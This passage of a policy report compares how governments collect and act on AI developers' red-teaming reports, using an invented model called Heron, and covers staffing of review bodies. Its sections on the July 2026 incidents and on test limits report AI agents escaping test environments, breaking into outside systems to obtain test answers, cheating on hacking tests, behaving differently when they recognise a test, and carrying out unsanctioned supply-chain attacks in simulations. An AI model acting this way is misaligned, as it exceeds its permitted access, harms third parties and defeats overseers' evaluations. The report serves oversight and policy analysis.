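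These companies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and have a way to monitor and respond to accidents. They must submit the results of this work to the Minister of Science and ICT. The Act leaves the details of the submission to a ministerial notice. A large foreign company without an address in Korea must appoint a local agent to handle the filing.

The "results" could include red-teaming findings, since testing is one way to assess a risk. But Article 32 does not mention red teaming, and a company could comply by describing its procedures and their outcome. An official might learn little more than that Heron's developer had identified the danger of cyberattacks and added a filter.

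The ministry can investigate a company that does not comply and order it to correct the problem. A company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), though the ministry has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year. The fine is too small to matter much to a frontier developer, so compliance depends mostly on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the ministry.

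### China

China's rules depend on who uses a service, regardless of the amount of computation. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. In practice this covers the big chatbots. The measures don't apply to models that a company uses only in-house.

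Before a service opens to the public, the provider must file with the cyberspace office of its province, which passes the application to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. A provider that skips the process risks a warning, an order to correct the violation, and, in serious cases, suspension of the service. Other laws on cybersecurity and data add fines.

A technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, sets out the assessment in unusual detail. Under the 2024 version, providers must check their service against every requirement and submit the results and supporting evidence when they file. They need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. They draw at least 1,000 of these at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. On separate sets of questions, the model must refuse at least 95%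 of the requests it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

Unlike the European Code, the Chinese process has pass marks, and officials can keep a service off the market. But the 31 risks mainly concern content: challenges to the political system, discrimination, breaches of commercial rules, and violations of other people's rights. The tests do not measure how much a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a network. Heron's developer could pass with high marks without mentioning the 18 successful attacks.

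### The United States federal government

No federal law requires developers to submit their red-teaming results. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 set up a scheme in which companies may give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release. The White House finished the framework for these reviews in August but has not published it, so outsiders cannot tell whether a developer is supposed to send its own test results with the model. CAISI also evaluates models under voluntary agreements, the first of which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024.

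Government testers with access to Heron might still not learn that its filter leaves out business customers, unless the company chose to tell them.

In October 2026 the White House said that reporting incidents was not optional. The statement named no penalties, so a company cannot tell from it what consequences, if any, it would face for not reporting. The statement concerned incidents, so it probably does not cover a dangerous result from a pre-release test.

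Federal policy could weaken the state laws in the meantime. An earlier executive order directs agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and DWT says the New York and California laws could be prime targets. Officials in both states could also let companies follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of the state's, if the federal government adopted rules at least about as strict. New York would still receive copies. This option does not cover the quarterly summaries.

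### The United Kingdom

The UK has the best-known testing institute, the AI Security Institute, but developers there have no duty to report. The institute tests frontier models before and after release because developers agree to it. In a 2025 statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs of the European drafting groups pointed out that the UK institute "does not even have regulation to enforce".

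In July 2024 the government said it would seek to impose legal duties on developers of the most powerful models. As far as the public record shows, no such duty was in force by December 2026. The Online Safety Act lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, demand information from the online services it covers, which include some chatbots. The Act deals with illegal and harmful content and does not require developers to submit their tests for dangerous abilities.

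The institute may still see more than some regulators do. A company that wants a useful evaluation has reasons to explain what its own testers found, and the institute can check those claims against the model. But the company can decline to share its findings, or share only some of them, without breaking any law.

### Which regimes bring in full reports

None of these regimes requires a full report in the strict sense, meaning one that includes every attempt. Even the European Model Report normally comes with only a sample of attempts. It includes the methods, results, fixes and known limitations, nearly always without redactions, and officials can ask for the rest. This may be better than receiving thousands of conversations at once, because a structured report with samples helps officials decide which ones to request.

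The European advantage depends on companies signing a voluntary code. If a company doesn't sign, the AI Office has to know what to ask it for.

China is the only other regime that regularly collects test results with supporting evidence, but its tests cover different dangers. Under South Korea's law, the ministry could obtain more than an outline if it insisted, but the small fine gives it little leverage. California and New York will learn about red teaming mostly from public web pages. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the California law, describes an approach in which companies disclose evidence about their risk management and government bodies verify their claims. The quarterly summaries give California little to check those claims against, which is one reason Newsom's request for independent verification matters.

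### Telling the public or telling an agency

The difference between Europe and California was partly deliberate. State Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored the California law, contrasted it with the European approach of private disclosure to government agencies. According to Mint, he argued that public disclosure creates greater accountability.

There are good reasons for his view. Outsiders can check a public document, as Reed and colleagues did, even if an agency is under political pressure not to. And in California and New York, a developer breaks the law if it makes a materially false or misleading public statement about catastrophic risk, including in a system card.

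The weakness of public documents is that a company can redact them to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Those exceptions are reasonable, but they cover most of what a full report adds to a system card. The company also makes the initial decision about what to remove.

Private disclosure removes the need for most of those cuts. Officials can see the successful attacks and compare results that companies wouldn't share with each other. A developer may also be franker about an unfixed weakness if attackers and investors won't read about it. But the public has to trust the agency to read the report, understand it and press the company when necessary. If the AI Office accepted a poor report, outsiders might never find out.

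Both systems combine public and confidential reporting. California has a confidential channel for assessments of internal risks, which lawmakers removed from public view, and European companies sometimes have to publish summaries. For red teaming, a sensible division would be to publish harmless figures, such as the number of attempts, and give the rest to an agency. No government has yet set up both parts. Europe has most of the confidential part, and a California company can meet its public duty with a summary that includes none of those figures.

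### The regimes compared

The table shows the position in early December 2026. New York's duties begin on 1 January 2027.

| Regime | Who must report | What they submit | To which body | When | If they do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, signatories of the Code | Providers of models with systemic risk (presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations) | Near-full Model Report with samples, unredacted except for national security; incidents | AI Office | By market release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report; incidents in 2 to 15 days | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |
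| EU, non-signatories | The same | Technical documentation, including red teaming where applicable; incidents | AI Office | Documentation on request; incidents without undue delay | The same |
| California | Developers above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; summaries only from those with revenue over $500 million | Summaries of internal-use risk; incidents. Other reports go to the public | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months or on the company's own schedule; incidents in 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only |
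| New York | As in California | As in California, plus registration | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | Within 30 days of each quarter's end; incidents in 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation, large developers only |
| South Korea | Developers above 10<sup>26</sup> operations that meet further conditions | Results of risk assessment and safety measures | Ministry of Science and ICT | Set by ministerial notice | Correction order, then a fine of up to 30 million won; grace period of at least a year |
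| China | Providers of public services that could influence opinion | Security assessment with evidence, mostly about content | Cyberspace Administration of China, through provincial offices | Before public launch | Warning, correction order or suspension; fines under other laws |
| US federal government | Nobody, for test results | Voluntary access to models; the White House says incident reports are not optional | CAISI and the federal review scheme | Up to 30 days before release | No penalty named |
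| United Kingdom | Nobody | Voluntary access to models | AI Security Institute | By agreement | Nothing |

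## What a department can do with a report

Requiring companies to submit full reports makes sense only if officials can act on them. Some uses of a report require only careful reading, but others require the legal power to question the company, access the model or keep it off the market. Most governments lack at least one of these powers.

### Receiving, reviewing, testing and approving

A department can receive a report without reading it. Reviewing the report means reading it critically and reaching a judgement, such as "20 attempts are too few to show that this filter works". Testing a model means having the department's own staff or hired experts attack it. Approving a model means giving the company a permission it needs before release.

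The European AI Office receives reports, may review them and, since August 2026, can also test models. It does not approve models, so a company may release one on the day it submits the report. If the developer of Heron, the invented model, told its customers that it had "filed a safety report with the EU", they would not know whether any official had read it. Of the governments compared above, only China's can hold back a service by withholding approval.

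### Checks that need only the documents

Officials can begin by checking whether the report is complete. Europe's Code of Practice lists what a Model Report must contain, so someone with no training in AI could notice that Heron's developer had left out its testers' qualifications. The department needs the power to demand whatever is missing. Officials cannot tell from this check whether the report's contents are true.

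Officials can then compare the report with what the company has told the public. Heron's system card described the weakness as "fixed before release", although the filter does not cover businesses that connect their own software to the model. Such a statement might break the law in California or New York, but neither state receives the report, so the attorney general in either one would have to learn of the problem some other way.

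In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, a rare public example of an outside review of a developer's risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses the company's argument that there was little risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend. The reviewers read only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It did neither, though METR made some minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

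The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to the safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The public version, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), has an appendix on how the company monitors its models, including a section on the limitations, but it omits examples that lowered the reviewers' opinion of that monitoring.

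They still agreed with the company about the level of risk, but a department should care about the monitoring because the company will need it once its models gain more dangerous abilities. This is only one case, and a risk report covers more than a red-teaming report does.

A department that holds reports from several companies can also compare them, which the companies cannot do because they do not see each other's files. The AI Office is in the best position to do this because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Amazon have all signed the Code. Suppose another developer had tested a filter like Heron's in nine languages and through business customers' software. An official who had read both reports would notice that Heron's specialists had retested only in English. Officials can make this kind of comparison even when the companies measure success differently, because it concerns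 which attacks each company tried. Comparing success rates is much riskier, for the reasons Chouldechova and colleagues give.

### Asking questions

Reviewers often learn the most by asking questions after they read a report. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on whether its models might sabotage its work or its customers' work, and gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) states that follow-up questions produced more non-public evidence and led to several revisions. For a review of Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, METR (2026) saw five passages withheld from the public and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of a review of another Anthropic report because it expected the company to change the public text.

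Anthropic cooperated with all this by choice, but some companies would rather not. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand documentation and any further information it needs to check a company's compliance. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what information is needed, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

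An official reviewing Heron could ask which ways of accessing the model the specialists had and had not tested. The developer would have to admit that they had not tested business customers' access, even if its report had made this hard to find, or give a false answer and risk a fine.

These fines come under Article 101. Christoph (2026) points out in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the maximum of 3% of turnover would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. He gives a lower maximum of 1% for companies that withhold information or refuse access to a model. That appears to be a mistake, since Article 101 sets a single maximum for all the violations it lists, and the Mondaq briefing also applies the 3% maximum to ignored requests.

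### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August 2026, about three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had reported the requests by the 26th.

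Some of the requests went to developers of the most advanced models, which the Commission did not name. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv what it wanted to know:

- how the companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

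The questions about outsiders come closest to red teaming, because a full answer would show which weaknesses those outsiders reported and whether the company fixed them. Virkkunen said not every provider got a request, since the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. Other requests, to more than 30 companies, dealt with copyright and training data.

According to Mätzler, the documents were titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv explains that if a company ignores one, the Commission can send a further request, and the company risks a penalty only if it also ignores that one. A developer could therefore gain some time by staying silent, though it would probably attract closer attention afterwards.

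As far as the public record shows, the Commission had not announced any result by early December. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), it was still reviewing replies on 11 October, some from Chinese companies, and a request does not mean a company has broken the law.

### The test-environment incidents of July 2026

On 9 July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. An AI agent found an unknown flaw in its test environment, used it to reach the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude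 models had got into other organisations' systems. A configuration error had connected the test environments to the internet, and the models got in through weak passwords or systems that required no password.

People in Brussels disagree about how the EU learned of the incidents. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that on 31 July, two days before the AI Office's new powers began, Commission officials said both companies had told them about the incidents before they became public. The officials were still talking to the companies and had not decided whether to follow up formally. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

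Both accounts could be true. A week before OpenAI took responsibility, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *OpenAI übernimmt Verantwortung für KI-Hackerangriff*. The Commission may have read about the attack first and then learned from OpenAI, before the public did, that OpenAI's models had carried it out. Only the dates of OpenAI's messages to the Commission would settle this.

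Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews, reported that by October the Commission had found the companies' voluntary answers insufficient and demanded more. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as an investigation by the AI Office. The Commission had not found any breach or imposed any penalty.

The EU AI Act generally exempts testing before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions, and some experts think it does not cover the July incidents. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act can apply when a model's escape from its test environment affects the EU market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack but that the duty may not cover future incidents. In September OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as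 RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company.

The legal doubt matters less for red-teaming reports than for incident notices. Once a company puts a model on the European market, it has to document the tests it ran beforehand. But if it keeps the model for its own use, it never has to submit a Model Report, and the AI Office might hear about a dangerous model only when something goes wrong.

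### Retesting selected findings

Officials who doubt a claim in a report can check it against the model. Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or when the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it raises an alert about a systemic risk. The Commission can carry out the evaluation itself or appoint experts to do it. Before asking for access to the model, it can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal testing and safeguards.

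The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) sets the terms of access. Under Article 2, the Commission's decision must specify the technical means, the components, the conditions and the time limit. The Commission can ask for the model's source code and weights, access to the computers that run the model, the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is working, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also set a minimum speed and volume for this access, and have the company stop logging what the evaluators do.

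These terms would fix several problems with the Heron retest. The Commission's evaluators could insist on no daily query limit, make 300 attempts instead of 20, work in several languages, switch the filter off for comparison, and reach the model through a business customer's software.

When the Commission appoints outside experts, it has to look at any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The company can object to a particular expert but cannot choose one.

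The Commission has not publicly used these powers, so the best evidence on government retesting comes from voluntary work by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute in 2025. CAISI found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on the user's behalf. According to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*, OpenAI's engineers at first thought other safeguards made the weaknesses useless to an attacker. The government researchers combined them with a known technique and could take over another person's agent about half of the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, according to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*.

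The UK institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and found more than a dozen weaknesses. OpenAI responded by changing its product, its policy enforcement and the training of its filters. Government testers also found a bypass of Anthropic's safeguards so general that the company completely restructured them instead of patching the flaw.

If OpenAI had written a full report on ChatGPT Agent before CAISI's tests, it would probably have rated the two weaknesses as harmless. Few officials could have disputed that rating from the text alone. Retesting corrected a judgement the company had made in good faith.

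### Warning other agencies

Some findings matter most to people who have no say over the developer. If models like Heron can help an unskilled attacker get into a company's network, the government's network defenders should hear about it, and so should hospitals and power companies. In 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave similar reasons for wanting American developers' results.

A department can use a report to warn network defenders, but it needs permission to share what it has learned, and a law that promises secrecy may rule that out. The warning can usually leave out the attack itself, including the conversations in which it worked. Defenders need to know which software is at risk, and that attackers may now get a model's help with a certain kind of break-in by spreading the request over a long conversation.

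Warning other developers is harder, because they need to know the technique to check their own models properly. Security researchers have dealt with this problem for decades by telling the makers of faulty software before they tell the public. In September 2025 AISI, the UK institute, published work with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on adapting that practice to AI safeguards.

### Requiring fixes and restricting release

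Article 93 allows the Commission to order a company to meet its obligations or reduce a risk. In the most extreme case, the Commission can restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A company can avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. Christoph compares this to European competition cases, in which companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour. Heron's developer, for example, might commit to extending its filter to business customers within 30 days.

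A report alone does not justify every order. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a company to reduce a risk when the Commission's own evaluation under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. After reading that the Heron filter misses business customers, the AI Office would still have to evaluate the model, or argue that leaving the gap open broke the developer's duty to reduce risks.

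In urgent cases, Article 5 of the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. This requires a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and at least a provisional finding that the company broke the law. The Commission may therefore find it hard to use these measures against a developer that has followed every rule and accurately described an alarming ability.

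Timing also limits the power. The Model Report may arrive only when the model goes on sale or later, so the Commission would probably be restricting a product that people already use. Customers may depend on the model by the time an official reads the report, and withdrawing the model would be far more disruptive than delaying its release would have been.

Fines take longer still, because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written reply and give it access to the documents behind the findings. Christoph uses the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to gauge the pace. The main duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. A frontier developer may replace its model several times in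 that period.

Officials outside Europe have weaker legal powers. The California and New York laws do not let an agency order a developer to fix a model, and CAISI cannot order anything. Yet OpenAI took no more than a day to fix the weaknesses that CAISI found, because they put its own customers at risk. Legal powers matter more when a fix would delay a release or make the product worse, for example by adding a filter that blocks many harmless requests.

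### Setting policy thresholds

Reports can also help officials decide which models a law should cover, which abilities should trigger stronger safeguards, or when an agency should start buying countermeasures. This takes several reports over time and the power to write or change rules.

Companies currently set most of these thresholds themselves. According to its August report, Anthropic had changed its thresholds for the automation of AI research and for help with new biological and chemical weapons since its previous report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR had seen a private version of the report and much other non-public data.

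The public cannot judge who was right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A department that had the evidence METR saw and did not need the company's consent could decide for itself whether a model had crossed the line.

A department might still not reach a clear answer. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about what it showed overall. A company that sets its own threshold can resolve such doubts in its own favour. A regulator could instead say in advance that a model counts as having crossed the threshold unless the evidence clearly shows otherwise.

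### What reading cannot show

A report contains only what somebody looked for. Anthropic had records of all three July incidents among its 140,000 test runs, but did not notice them until it searched after OpenAI's announcement. An official who had received the records of all 140,000 runs would have needed about 11,700 hours to read them at five minutes each, or more than six years of one person's work. Software can search them much faster, but someone has to think to look for a model that left its test environment.

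The developer also chose the tests. If nobody at the company thought to test Heron's filter in Portuguese, the report would not mention Portuguese. A department can find some of these gaps by comparing several companies' reports, but not the gaps that every company shares. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can put a model in every possible situation and that the company has to rely on tests in more limited settings.

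Models can also cheat. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its tests of models' hacking abilities. The agent that broke into Hugging Face for the answers to its test is an extreme example. Cheating makes a score hard to interpret. If Heron solves 60 of 100 hacking tasks, and the records show that it looked up the answers to 15 of them, its real score could be anywhere from 45 to 60, depending on how many of the 15 it could have solved without looking up the answers. A system card would probably report only the score of 60.

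In a case like this, the cheating may be more worrying than the score, because a model that gets out of its test environment has shown an ability the test was not measuring. A reviewer with the full records might notice this, which is a good reason to ask for records as well as scores.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about what a test was for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one would expect a model to behave better when tested and so look safer than it is. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for ranking them. A department should be more careful with the exact figures, which may be too high or too low.

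### Whether governments should test instead

Given these limits, a government might do better to spend its money on testing instead of reports, because testing does not depend on the company's account. Testing in 2025 led to fixes, including one for weaknesses that the company's engineers had dismissed. In September 2026 AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks compromise software that other programs rely on. An official could have learned this from a company's report only if the company had run the same test. Christoph worries that European enforcement could produce "paperwork that satisfies a legal requirement without generating actionable safety information".

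Government testers in 2025 had more than the model to work with. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI gave the UK institute internal guidance on its safety policies, prototypes of its safeguards, access to its monitoring models, and versions of the model with no safeguards. Anthropic concluded that government testers find more sophisticated weaknesses when they have deeper access. Much of the material OpenAI shared belongs in a full report.

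A good lead in a company's report can make testers much more likely to find a weakness. Suppose an institute has time for 200 attempts, spread across 50 kinds of request. Requests of one kind succeed 5% of the time, and the others never do. If the testers make four attempts of each kind, their chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or about 19%. If the company's report mentions trouble with the right kind and they spend 100 attempts on it, their chance is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or more than 99%, and they still have 100 attempts left for things the company did not try.

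The advantage disappears if the report leads testers to look in the wrong place. Testers who have read that a company worried about long conversations may spend all their time on those and miss a simpler attack that the company also missed. An institute can guard against this by having some testers attack the model before they read the report.

Testing the finished model also misses things that a report can cover, such as which weaknesses the company found and left alone, and whether it properly monitors its own internal use of the model. METR tried another approach in its *Frontier Risk Report*, a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside AI companies might act against their developers' wishes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in early 2026. The Commission could attempt something similar, since Article 92 evaluations can include the same access that a company's employees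 have. Its evaluators would still need to know what to ask for, and a full report is the most obvious place to find out.

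## The staff, tools and money a review needs

A full report is of little use if a department's staff cannot read it critically or finish it in time to act on it. A competent review needs people from several professions, access to the model, computers that can safely hold the files, and money. The European AI Office has some of each, though it has struggled to hire. It is much less clear how well prepared the offices in California and New York are.

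### What a competent review takes

The report on Heron, the invented model, would need several kinds of reader. An engineer who knows how companies train models would ask how much the released fifth version differs from the third, which the specialists attacked first. A cybersecurity specialist would judge whether the 18 successful conversations would really help a novice, and so whether "high" or "critical" is the better rating. Someone comfortable with statistics would see that 20 attempts are too few. A lawyer would work out whether the gap for business customers breaks the developer's legal duties and word the department's questions so the company could not easily dodge them.

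The department would need a biologist to review dangers from pathogens and a chemist to review those from chemical weapons. A general scientific education is not enough. A reader has to know a virology test to notice, as Reed and colleagues did, that OpenAI had used an easier format of it.

Some results may be classified, and a specialist without a security clearance cannot read them. Clearances can take months, so a department has to apply for them long before the first report arrives.

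Reviewers need computers separate from the ordinary office network because the files may contain working attacks. They also need software that can search thousands of conversations, and access to the model. A business customer's account would be enough to check whether Heron's filter still misses business customers. Checking a pre-mitigation result requires a version with the safeguards off, which only the developer can supply.

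The department also needs time before release. A review might take 28 days, with one week for reviewers to read the report and write questions, two for the developer to answer, and one for the reviewers to finish. That just fits into the 30 days before release for which companies may give the US government access to a model. In Europe the report can arrive on the day of release, so the same review would end four weeks after the public got the model. Spending more on staff would shorten the reviewers' two weeks but not the developer's.

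### The European AI Office

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports, citing a Commission official, that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams in July 2026. The safety team had 38 people and the regulation and compliance team had 34. The other half of the office mostly works on other things, such as promoting AI in health care and robotics.

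Other counts of the safety team are close to this one. *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian news report from tportal, gives a figure of 37 officials. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, put it at more than 40. She told the European Parliament that most of them had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

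The Commission does not seem to have published how many of these people read the Model Reports that companies submit. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter enforcement, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement. They also have other duties. In August, for example, the office sent requests, some about safety and some about other matters, to more than 30 companies, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If a third of the enforcement staff worked mainly on Model Reports, that would be about 12 people.

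In the summer, the office's 38 extra posts were still only a Commission proposal, according to Soares, and they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) nevertheless described the office as "now expanding" by 38 people. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the number at about 40 contract positions, which the Commission expects to become available during 2027.

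The EU AI Office fell behind on earlier recruitment. In autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would have brought it to about 160, but it had only 145 the following July. In between, *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported a plan to hire 53 more for additional enforcement duties.

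Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has called for at least 200 in the safety and compliance units, which had 72 in July. Both figures presumably cover investigations, legal cases and model testing as well as reading reports. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a September 2026 New York Times finding that limits on staff and money had hampered enforcement of the AI Act.

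Pay is one reason for the slow growth. Transformer found job postings with salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, though EU staff pay little tax on them. Technical workers at leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. Hiring takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Commission staff must be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to balance nationalities. Many qualified Europeans have already moved to the United States, or prefer London or Paris to Brussels.

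Senior posts have been hard to fill too. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until January 2026, when the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse. According to tportal, he is a long-serving official with a doctorate in neuroscience who had worked on telecoms policy and roaming charges but had no direct experience in AI safety. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still vacant in autumn 2025. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, held it by August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

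### Washington and London

CAISI, the US testing institute, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 on a small budget. Congress gives it $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The 2026 budget agreement, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, allocates "up to" that amount, so CAISI could receive less. Its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, received $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for full funding.

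The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* puts CAISI's staff at "fewer than 200". The true number is probably far smaller, because the institute's $10 million split among 200 people would be $50,000 each, even if it spent nothing on computers.

CAISI had three directors in 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lasted four days in April before the White House pushed him out. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent institute, became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By November CAISI still had no permanent head, had lost other staff and had stopped publishing its research. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

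In October the administration was planning to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Supporters told AP that closer ties to the White House could bring the institute prominence and perhaps money. Critics fear political influence over its findings. If the three officials stop doing technical work, that will be a serious loss for such a small office.

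CAISI could get more money. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said in January that it could "benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). In June a House committee advanced a bill that would put the institute into law and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A separate discussion draft proposed $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance website. The budget was still $10 million in November.

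The UK's AI Security Institute is much larger. According to Transformer, it had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, and started with £100 million. The AI Office had €46.5 million. If AP's comparison with CAISI is right, the institute now spends roughly $80 million a year. It can pay more than usual civil-service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, credits a design that freed it from much government bureaucracy. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025.

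### California and New York

Neither California nor New York appears to have announced how many people will read its AI filings or what expertise they will have. California's Office of Emergency Services mostly prepares for and responds to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. AI filings go to its cybersecurity centre, which should be able to judge a hacking risk but may have no biologists. New York's new office is part of a department that has long supervised banks.

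Both states receive mostly short summaries, so they need far fewer readers than Brussels does. The same staff could not cope if either state began requiring full reports, or evidence that officials would have to verify.

| Body | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 145, with 72 in the safety and compliance units (July 2026) | €46.5 million, against £100 million for the UK institute at its launch |
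| CAISI (US) | Fewer than 200, probably far fewer | Up to $10 million a year |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | About 250, including 90 technical staff (August 2025) | Roughly $80 million a year |
| California Office of Emergency Services | No public figure for AI filings | No public figure for AI filings |
| New York DIGIT | No public figure | Large developers share the operating costs |

### How many reviewers a department needs

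No government has published how many hours a review takes, so every number in this example is an assumption. Suppose that ten companies each send a department six reports or substantial updates a year, and that each review takes 150 hours. An engineer might spend 50 of those hours, a specialist in the particular danger 50, and a lawyer 15. The other 35 would go to questions for the company and a second reading by a colleague.

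Reviewing 60 reports a year at 150 hours each takes 9,000 hours. If each official spends 1,500 hours a year on reviews, the department needs six officials. If a review took 300 hours, the department would need 12.

Six reviewers are enough only if the reports arrive evenly. If three arrive in one fortnight and the department wants to finish them in that time, the work takes 450 hours. A reviewer has about 60 hours a fortnight after meetings and other work, so the department needs 7.5 reviewers.

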